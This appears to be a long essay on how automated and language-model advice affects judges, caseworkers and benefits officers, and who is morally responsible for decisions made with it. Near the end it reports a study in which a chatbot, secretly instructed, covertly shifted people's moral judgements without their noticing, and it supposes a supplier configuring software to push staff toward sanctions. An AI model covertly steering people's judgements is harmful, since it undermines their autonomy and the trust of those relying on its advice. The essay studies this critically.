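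Posner and Saran ran GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, 25 times on each of the eight versions. It gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges did so only 52% of the time, and the figures for the rule and the standard can be worked out from the published counts:

| Decider | Expected answer under the rule | Expected answer under the standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges | 77% (10 of 13) | 46% (22 of 48) | 52% |
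| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the other models Posner and Saran tried scored between 50% and 92%. The result for GPT-4.1, an older model, shows that consistent answers can be wrong. It chose the friends' home state every time, even in Wyoming, where the rule plainly required the place of the accident.

GPT-5's perfect score under the Wyoming rule is good evidence that it can apply clear law to facts. The South Dakota score is harder to interpret, because Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer. The standard tells judges to consider where the injury and the conduct took place as well as where the parties lived, and the official commentary says only that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were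 all there. If that choice was permissible, GPT-5 consistently chose one permissible reading rather than avoiding an error.

Some of the judges, however, made a mistake rather than exercising discretion. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 treated the friends as living in different states, usually because the driver had moved after the accident. This was a clear mistake, because the law depends on where they lived at the time of the accident. A model that flagged the mistake would have helped any of those judges, however they then weighed the other factors.

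Some judges may also have wanted the victim to receive full compensation. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas limit, whereas 46% would have done so if they had all given the expected answers, but the study was too small to establish a bias. None of the 17 judges who chose Nebraska law against the expected answer in South Dakota mentioned the limit. When GPT-4o made the same choice in an earlier test, it mentioned the limit in 7 of 21 opinions.

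Choi warns that repeated runs of one model are not like a sample of different judges. Posner and Saran agree, and compare these runs to repeated answers from the same person. Their 200 runs cover eight versions of one dispute. The results did not change when they gave GPT-5 new instructions saying that it was in an experiment and what the experiment varied. That is reassuring, but it is a small test of wording compared with Choi's 2,000 versions of each question.

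### What is left for the officer

Suppose a model searches the benefits department's past decisions and finds 40 claimants who missed an interview to care for a relative. Officers excused 22 of them, nearly all of whom had rung the office the same day. This claimant rang two days later. The officer could hardly have found that pattern himself, and it might stop him from treating her more harshly than similar claimants without realising it.

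But the pattern doesn't show that ringing the same day *should* matter. Officers may have thought that people who ring promptly are more likely to be telling the truth. If so, a statement from the claimant's neighbour might be equally good evidence. The officer still has to decide whether there was a good reason for the past practice and whether that reason applies to this claimant.

He should give more weight to a prediction about the tribunal, because the tribunal can overturn his decision. If the tribunal would almost certainly excuse the claimant, a sanction would only leave her without money until her appeal. The tribunal's members cannot use the prediction in the same way. If they excused her because the model predicted that they would, nobody would have considered whether she had good cause.

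The model could also give an argument for one reading, such as that sanctions exist to encourage attendance, and no sanction would have persuaded a daughter to leave her father on the floor. The officer can assess that argument as he would a colleague's. He has less reason to rely on the model's output if it only states that the generous reading is better. He would then need evidence that the model tends to choose the better of two permissible readings, and researchers can't test this without knowing which reading is better in each test case. Even if Dworkin is right that every hard case has a correct answer, the people marking the test would have to agree on what it was.

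*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any human or computer can produce words, but that a legitimate legal interpretation requires "something more", and that supporters of language models cannot yet say what this is. In the benefits case, part of the answer is authority, because the regulations give the officer the job of deciding and the claimant can challenge his reading. Posner made a similar point about close calls in an April 2026 lecture. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him as saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The claimant should get a better decision than a coin flip, but she also needs a person she can argue with.

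For an officer in this position, Bard's answer about the trampoline is a better model of advice than ChatGPT's. It showed that the result depended on which definition the judge adopted, and left that choice to him. Similar advice about "good cause" might explain that the claimant qualifies if the phrase means a reason a sensible person would act on, but not if it also requires her to have rung as soon as she could. An officer with forty files to finish might still prefer a yes-or-no answer.

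## How does automated advice change what people decide?

An officer who gets a yes-or-no answer from a machine can accept it, ignore it or let it change his mind a little. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice. They ask people for an estimate, show them some advice, ask for a final estimate, and calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

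Suppose the benefits officer first estimates a 40% chance that the claimant will miss her next interview. The software's estimate is 80%, and he revises his to 70%. He has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the software's estimate, so the weight he gave the advice is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if he had kept his own estimate and 1 if he had adopted the software's.

Measuring the weight people give to advice requires a numerical answer and an estimate made before they see the advice, but an officer who imposes a sanction gives neither. The measure also doesn't show whether someone was right to change their estimate. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group copied it and the other half ignored it. Researchers who study real decisions therefore usually compare cases decided with the advice and without it.

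### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Much of the early research concerned aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid tended to miss problems it failed to flag (errors of omission). Many also followed its wrong instructions even though their instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The benefits officer would make an error of commission if he accepted a recommendation stating that the claimant never rang, even though her file contained a note of the call.

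People can also trust machines too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Those who had seen a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human, an effect called algorithm aversion. In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that laypeople gave the same numerical advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The results are compatible because the laypeople had generally not seen the algorithm fail.

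De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias and research on algorithm aversion examine different tasks. Work on automation bias mostly concerns cockpits and diagnosis, where somebody could find out the truth at the time. Work on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do, where every forecaster makes mistakes. Applying a vague rule is a third kind of task. If the officer accepts advice that "good cause" never covers the care of relatives, no evidence in the file could show the advice to be wrong. Strictly speaking, he has therefore not shown automation bias, even if he accepted the advice without thinking.

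### Judges with a risk score

Some of the best evidence on how automated advice affects judges comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. As in Houston, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to appear in court or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

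Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim data on 1,891 cases. When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it 75.5% of the time, which sounds like heavy reliance. But the decision also matched it 69.9% of the time when the judge had not seen it. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or removed about one disagreement in five. The published counts show how often the judge demanded cash:

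| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on signature | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The advice changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, but had almost no effect on how many did. Ben-Michael and his co-authors count a decision as a mistake if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature who then missed court or offended. Judges made these mistakes at about the same rate with the advice as without it.

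Kosuke Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect in an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They found only suggestive evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women regardless of risk and stricter for men with high scores, changes that an average can hide. Grimon and Mills note in *Better Together?* (2025) that the trial evaluated a single judge, so another judge might respond quite differently.

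In 2002, courts across Virginia began to use a risk score when sentencing people for drug offences, theft and fraud. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the sentencing form recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had nearly identical risk scores, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Defendants who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

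Judges still rejected much of the advice. Fewer than half of the defendants with a ticked box received the alternative punishment, and judges seemed to use the scores less as time went on. The scores did not change the overall rate of imprisonment for these offences, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Part of the explanation is that judges had aims the score did not include. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for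 the young.

A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may believe the forecast but think that young people deserve less punishment. Defenders of human deciders want to protect this kind of value judgement. But judges were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same high scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. The judges' discretion allowed both kinds of leniency. Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors partly shaped some of the decisions that Stevenson and Doleac attribute to judges.

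Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but sentences fell on average after the courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently offended again. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, advice can change decisions without changing anyone's opinion of the case, by making one option safer for the decision-maker.

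In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. But the evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and most of the tools courts use add up a few facts, much like a checklist. It is therefore weak evidence about how a judge would respond to a language model that writes persuasive paragraphs about the defendant.

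### When the score is wrong

A more direct test of automation bias is whether people follow a score less when it is wrong. Such a test arose by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. For the riskiest cases, the software labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so staff had been seeing wrong scores.

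De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they may have noticed that the score didn't fit. However, most of the errors were small, and they were not randomly assigned to cases as they would be in an experiment.

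Staff also departed from the tool in ways that affected racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, calculate what would have happened if the county had simply obeyed it:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
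| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The first two rows show that staff more than halved the gap in the tool's output. Stapleton and her co-authors first reported gaps of 20 and 9 points, then revised them when the county supplied better data. The third row shows that the gap was almost the same before the tool was in use, which makes the result less impressive. Staff may have corrected the tool, or they may have kept investigating about the same share of each group as before. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so staff did not ignore it altogether.

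The new data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff using it were right for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They add that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so it is unfair to judge them by how well they predicted those outcomes.

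Human overrides can also make things worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes Alex Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that set a recommended bail decision based on risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The paper also describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring a machine were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. The Allegheny staff show that people can resist mistaken advice, at least when they have information of their own, but other people may not. The benefits officer has such information if he reads the claimant's letter before he signs.

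### Influence without obedience

Advice can help people even when they do not follow it. Grimon and Mills ran a trial covering 4,681 children at a child-protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The score mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not reflect the new allegation.

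The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, but they did not investigate more families as a result or choose children with high scores more often. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. Measuring only how closely decisions followed the score would have missed these differences.

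The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When the score was available, the notes more often mentioned who else lived with the child, who had custody, and what was new compared with the family's past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together an old history and left them more time to consider the present allegation. They can't rule out the simpler possibility that seeing any number reminded people to consider the family's past.

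Lee and her co-authors tested whether the particular score an admissions officer sees affects the decision. They worked with a selective American university whose officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. Two models, trained on slightly different past data, were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score to show, so they could measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity: how much more likely a favourable decision becomes when the decision-maker sees the higher of the two scores. The measure does not require knowing which applicants deserved a place, so it is well suited to cases where the right decision is unsettled.

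Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which model the university used. The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of applicants with conflicting scores got in when the lower score appeared, so an effect of one percentage point would still raise their chances by about a quarter. The two scores also differed by only about 1.5 points on average across all applicants. The officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have taken them seriously without caring much whether an applicant got a 6 or a 7.

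If people don't simply follow a score, they must be using something else to decide. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for it in records from a trial at Georgia State University that assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers who had an algorithmic warning system. Over four years, the advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did in each, such as telling a student to change courses or see a teacher. The researchers tested whether these actions were linked to later results among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If they were, the advisers may have known something useful that the data left out.

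Five kinds of action passed the test, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such knowledge. Notes from the meetings mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. But the researchers say that passing the test is necessary for expertise and doesn't prove it. A link could also appear because the advice itself affected the student's results. The researchers also lacked the risk predictions the advisers had seen, so they couldn't measure how often advisers followed the system.

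### Advice on moral questions

The tools in courts and agencies mostly predict future events. Other experiments test advice on moral questions, where no later event can show that the advice was right. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers included arguments both for and against the sacrifice. They then showed 767 Americans one answer each, followed by a version of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it, even when they knew the argument came from a chatbot.

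In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl later tested whether giving a reason for the advice mattered. Some participants received a reason for not sacrificing one person to save five, and others received only the advice. The advice alone influenced judgments just as much, even when participants believed it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If they are right, an officer may welcome a recommendation and still have no reasons to give a claimant who asks for them.

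*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced participants about as much as an expert's, but it did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. Both advisers had more influence on people who were more afraid of being wrong. Their level of trust in AI did not explain this, so training officers to be sceptical of computers may not help those who are mainly anxious about making a mistake.

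Advice can even move people away from widely shared moral views. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that many people would give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everybody else in the room had given it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapts his method to moral dilemmas. Its 165 participants saw answers that contradicted generally accepted moral norms, either from a majority of people or from an AI model. A model that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as the human majority did.

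These effects look much larger than those in courts and admissions offices. One reason may be that the participants were mostly ordinary people judging invented cases, with no experience of the task and nobody to answer to. The advice also differed in form, since a chatbot states what is right, while people have to interpret a risk score. Moral judgments might also be easier to influence than predictions. The studies differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. An experiment that gave working officials moral advice from a current language model about their own cases would be more informative.

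The advice itself can also change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favourable to whatever produces the best total result. An office that relied on such a model might start to decide cases differently after a software update, even if no official had changed a policy.

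### Do people notice?

In the 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, about 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many were probably right, because they already agreed with the advice they read. But the judgements participants thought they would have made on their own also leaned towards whichever advice they had read, so some must have underestimated its effect.

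*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements and four with a chatbot given no such instructions. Only the first chatbot changed their ratings, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the changes were larger two weeks later. It could make people stricter or more lenient, though it did not change how much punishment they favoured. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and did not realise that one was trying to persuade them. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A benefits department would presumably not set up its software to manipulate its own staff, but a supplier that wanted more sanctions could.

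Even an honest and attentive official would find it hard to notice the influence of ordinary advice. When the Dane County judge saw the recommendation, 75.5% of decisions matched it, and 69.9% would probably have matched it anyway. If seeing the recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, it accounts for about 7% of the matching decisions. A judge who said "I would have done the same without it" after each matching decision would then be right more than nine times in ten, but could not tell which statements were false. Similarly, the benefits officer may sincerely tell the claimant that the software made no difference to her case, and neither of them can check.

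The office could check how the recommendation affects decisions across many cases by hiding it in a random sample of files and comparing the results. It could also ask officers to write down a provisional decision before they see the software's. That would take longer, but it would leave a record of what each officer thought first, which would help anyone who later has to work out how much of a decision was the officer's own.

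### Clear cases and unsettled ones

There is very little evidence on whether people rely on advice most when the rules give them no answer. None of these studies varied whether the applicable rules settled a case while keeping everything else the same, and the partial evidence is mixed.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite older research which found that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance on machines. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado study, nearly all the benefit of the score came from complicated cases. The index of hospital visits fell by about 0.1 standard deviations among children whose team had written words like "unclear" or a question mark in its notes, and hardly at all among the others. But Grimon and Mills measured how much the score helped, not over-reliance on it, and the teams had not followed it mechanically in either group. The teams' doubts were also often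 about what had happened to a child rather than about what a rule meant.

The admissions experiment seems to suggest the opposite. The two models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the range, whom Lee and colleagues describe as the least certain cases, yet the choice of score made no detectable difference. However, the university admitted only about 5% of applicants, so many of those in the middle were probably clear rejections. The difference was also close to zero among applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10, and who had a more realistic chance of admission. This is better evidence that the scores did not decide close cases, although the group was smaller.

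An experiment in the benefits office could test this question. Some files would describe a claimant who was unconscious in hospital, which is plainly good cause, and others would describe a claimant whose father had fallen. Each officer would see a randomly chosen recommendation to sanction or excuse the claimant. The researchers would compare how often the recommendation changed the decision in each kind of file.

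They should also ask officers how confident they were, because advice can change more decisions in unsettled cases even if officers give it the same weight everywhere. Suppose an officer imposes a sanction whenever he is more than 50% confident that it is right, the software reports 80%, and he gives its advice a weight of 0.25. For the claimant in hospital, his confidence rises from 10% to 27.5%, so he still excuses her. For the woman whose father fell, it rises from 45% to 53.75%, so he sanctions her. He gave the advice the same weight in both cases, but it changed only the second decision. If his colleagues are equally unsure and see the same recommendation, it will push them all in the same direction, and the department could change many of these decisions by adjusting the software, even though each officer's confidence would shift only a little.

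## Is a person who follows automated advice still morally responsible?

In Matthias's example, a lift left an executive stranded on the 34th floor although nobody had decided that it should. But the software only recommended the sanction, and the claimant would have kept her money if the officer had refused to sign. He made the decision, could have decided otherwise, and knew he was stopping her payments for four weeks. So the usual worry about machines that act outside anyone's control doesn't directly apply to an automated advisor. The control condition becomes a problem only if the officer had a formal power to refuse but couldn't use it in practice.

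The epistemic condition, what a person knew or could have known, is harder to meet. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people may know what they are doing under one description but not under another. If John took the gym's treadmill button for a light switch, he knew he was pressing a switch but not that he was starting Mary's treadmill. The officer knows he is sanctioning a claimant. But if the software learned from officers who were harsher on Fridays, he may also be punishing her because it is Friday, with no way to find out. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, describes this as a kind of ignorance Aristotle recognised, where people don't know enough about the instrument they are using.

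### Disagreeing with a machine that gives no reasons

In Baum and colleagues' main example, a human resources manager called Herbert uses software to help fill a senior post. The software is biased and recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. A trustworthy body has accredited the software, so Herbert has no reason to suspect bias, and he follows the recommendation. Baum and colleagues hold that he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

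Baum and colleagues think it matters that someone is responsible. People who can expect blame have a reason to be careful. Justice matters too, and they illustrate this by comparing April, whom an automated system harmed, with Berta, whom a natural disaster harmed. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built, sold and used the system that harmed April, and she can reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong and make amends. The developers are often poor candidates for this responsibility, since they may have built the best system possible and been unable to foresee this particular result. Baum and colleagues therefore want someone like Herbert to make the final decision and to know enough to be responsible for it.

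Herbert is worse off when he disagrees with the software's recommendation. Suppose he reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in the top three because of her experience, her grades at Yale and a foreign language, but the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that following either his own judgment or the software's recommendation would be arbitrary. They say the software adds nothing when its recommendation matches his judgment, so advice without reasons is either pointless or an obstacle to responsibility.

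This is too strong, because agreement can be informative. Suppose the officer and the software each predict correctly 70% of the time whether a claimant will attend an interview, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so when they agree, they are right 49/58 = 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, which is Herbert's predicament. But if the software is right 80% of the time, it is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or 63%, and the officer should usually follow it even without knowing its reasons.

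Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can settle some disagreements, but argue that the two records may be equally good and that a record can be hard to establish. Their second point is decisive for unsettled cases, since nobody can count how often the officer or the software has been right about "good cause".

The officer is less helpless than Herbert, though. If he wants to excuse the claimant and the software recommends a sanction without an explanation, he still has his original reasons, which are that her father was on the floor and she stayed until a neighbour came. The disagreement gives him a reason to check whether he has missed a fact. If he finds nothing, he can excuse her and explain why, but he could not explain a sanction. So on a question of value, the lack of reasons counts mainly against following the advice.

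### What a useful explanation contains

Baum and colleagues want software to explain its recommendations in terms of reasons. They distinguish facts that really favour a decision from considerations that someone treats as favouring it, perhaps wrongly. An explanation should report the second kind, so that the person can see whether the software has a fact wrong or has given it too much or too little weight.

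In another version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the software gives the degree no value and counts it as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has low standards in this version, thinks the bribe shows that she comes from a rich and well-connected family. Once he sees the software's reasons, he may change his mind or overrule the software, and he is responsible for the decision either way.

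Many explanation methods provide less than this. A counterfactual explanation, for example, identifies a change that would have altered the result. The benefits software might report that it would have recommended excusing the claimant if she had phoned the same day. The officer still wouldn't know whether the software had treated the delay as evidence that she invented the fall or as a failing in itself.

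It is also unclear whether a system trained on past decisions has reasons that it could report. Baum and colleagues use "reason" loosely, for any information that plays the right part in producing the output, and they concede that the real process may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Some methods instead explain a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases, but this explanation may be wrong about what produced the recommendation. Such an error would matter a great deal to someone auditing the software, but less to an officer who examines the stated reason, finds it good and adopts it, because he can then use that reason to defend the decision however the system produced the recommendation.

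### Values built into the tool

Even an officer who knows all the facts may sign a decision that expresses someone else's values. Zeiser imagines Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse team, likes a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. Her choice expresses these preferences when she reads every application herself. But if she is short of time, she lets software rank the applicants without knowing how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a stated commitment to diversity.

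Zeiser says there is an attributability gap when a tool relies on values that significantly affect a decision and the decider has not endorsed them. If Susan uses software to help her decide, she has to know its values for the choice to be fully hers, even if its values happen to match her own. The gap can also arise without an error, because the software could get every fact right and still weigh the facts in a way that Susan would reject.

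A person who receives automated advice could find out what priorities are built into the software and decide whether she agrees with them, or she could adjust the software to match her own. Adjustment makes sense for a patient choosing a treatment. It is less attractive in a benefits office, because if each officer adjusted the software to match his own priorities, the outcome of a claim would again depend on which officer handled it.

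Another remedy is to use tools that describe a case without recommending what to do. A program that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous leaves the doctor free to remove it, watch it or do nothing. But Zeiser argues that descriptions rest on values too. Someone had to decide how much evidence the program needs before it flags a mole, and a lower threshold means fewer missed cancers but more needless operations. A tool that reports how many interviews a claimant has missed must either count or leave out the one she missed while in hospital. An officer who thinks it unfair to count such absences may be relying every day on totals that include them, without realising it.

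These choices can do harm even if nobody made them deliberately. Zeiser cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. The main cause was unrepresentative training data. Correcting the data also requires a judgement about whom it should represent, so more careful work would not produce a tool free of values.

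A decision probably doesn't become less one's own every time it reflects a value one hasn't endorsed. An officer who defers to software because he is modest, or because he wants to go home, expresses his modesty or his impatience. Zeiser's point is better put as the claim that the officer owns the deference but not the judgement that caring for a father is no excuse. Zeiser allows that ownership comes in degrees and that some decisions don't need much of it, but ownership matters for the sanction because the claimant wants someone to defend that judgement.

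### Handing over judgement

Other writers worry about what repeated deference does to people. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers cannot be moral agents, and that systems which leave people only mechanical tasks weaken their sense of responsibility. They discussed APACHE, a program that helps hospital staff decide when to withdraw life support in intensive care. Staff might begin by treating its output as one opinion among several and end up acting on it almost automatically. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that a computer interface can create between people and their actions. The studies described earlier suggest that how much people defer varies a lot between settings.

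In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) asks when giving decisions to computers is a rational transfer of authority and when it is an irresponsible abdication of autonomy. Kuflik thinks there must be some limit, because a meaningful life requires us to use our own faculties and connect with other people. This is a better argument against letting a computer run one's own life than against the officer's conduct. The officer could let the software decide his cases and still lead a meaningful life outside work, but that would not help the claimant.

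The effect on the officer's abilities is more relevant. If he has accepted every recommendation for a year, he may no longer notice a bad one. Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that people who let their judgement erode in this way can be to blame for it, unless someone deceived or forced them, because they remained free to look for better information. The officer's poor judgement would then excuse him no more than failing to read a file would.

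Jeroen van den Hoven describes some users of expert systems as "epistemically enslaved". Rooksby (2009) replies that this condition is very common, does not automatically destroy autonomy, and is a poor guide to who is responsible when things go wrong. This seems right, though incomplete. Most people depend on information they cannot check, and whether they are to blame depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on it.

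### Relying on an opaque tool is a choice

The officer may not know why the software recommended a sanction, but he is aware of his ignorance. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such systems. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, humans are responsible for harms we can trace to them, and when we cannot trace a harm to humans, there is no fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

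The second half is too quick, because April's demand for someone to blame may be reasonable even if nobody meets the conditions. The company could have arranged its hiring so that somebody would. Danaher accepts that there are gaps but thinks we should welcome some of them. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and not having to make them can be a relief. An officer who has to choose between equal treatment and mercy forty times a day might well be relieved to stop. But the claimant would have to live with the result and would no longer have a person to ask about it.

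The first half of Tigard's argument is more persuasive. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) reports the view of Sebastian Köhler and colleagues that a tool's opacity is simply something people should consider before they use it. Relying on the tool is then an act for which they may or may not be to blame. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a system that is more accurate than doctors still owes the patient an explanation and perhaps an apology, but "I used something better than my own judgement" may be a good explanation.

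Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby reject this defence in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023). According to Giubilini, they object that it assumes doctors fulfil their duty of care by using the more accurate tool, when the duty may also require more time with the patient. Giubilini replies that a critic would have to explain how doctors could do better without the tool, and that if doctors need more time, the fault may lie with whoever runs the hospital.

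Good average performance can also mislead. Babushkina describes someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal without seeing it, with only a program's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog and not a wolf. The program has a high success rate, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. It therefore uses snow to identify wolves and could easily misclassify a wolf on grass as a dog. Before bringing the animal home to a family, a responsible person would ask what the success rate was based on.

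Unlike a doctor who picks a diagnostic tool, the officer uses software that his department chose for him. The department is to blame if it never asked what the software had learned from past decisions. The officer is to blame for relying on it in this case if the file gave him reason to doubt it. Tigard's approach can therefore find someone accountable in many cases that look like gaps in responsibility, but accountable for the reliance on the software rather than for the sanction itself. The claimant may learn why the officer trusted the software and still not learn why her father's fall didn't count.

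### Are human experts any different?

People also rely on human experts whose reasons they cannot check. Giubilini cites Alex London's observation that much ordinary medical decision-making is opaque even to the doctors involved, and patients still hold doctors responsible. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper on the responsibility of developers, quotes Tigard's remark that "fully functional adult human beings also fail to provide adequate reasons". *Find the Gap* (2024) adds that if gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, we could not make sense of holding one another responsible.

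To test the comparison, suppose the officer asks the department's doctor whether the father's injuries meant that someone had to stay with him. The officer can't check the doctor's medical opinion any better than the software's calculation. But he can ask whether it would have been safe to leave for ten minutes to make a phone call, and the doctor can ask about details he hadn't thought to mention. If the doctor was careless, the claimant can hold the doctor responsible as well as the officer. The software can't be blamed, so the claimant has to look for someone at the supplier or the department.

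Experts are also worth trusting partly because they can be blamed. *Find the Gap* draws on work by Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer to argue that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them more responsible. A doctor who receives a complaint about a hasty opinion will probably take more care. A supplier can retrain its software after a complaint, but then the supplier, not the software, has responded to the criticism.

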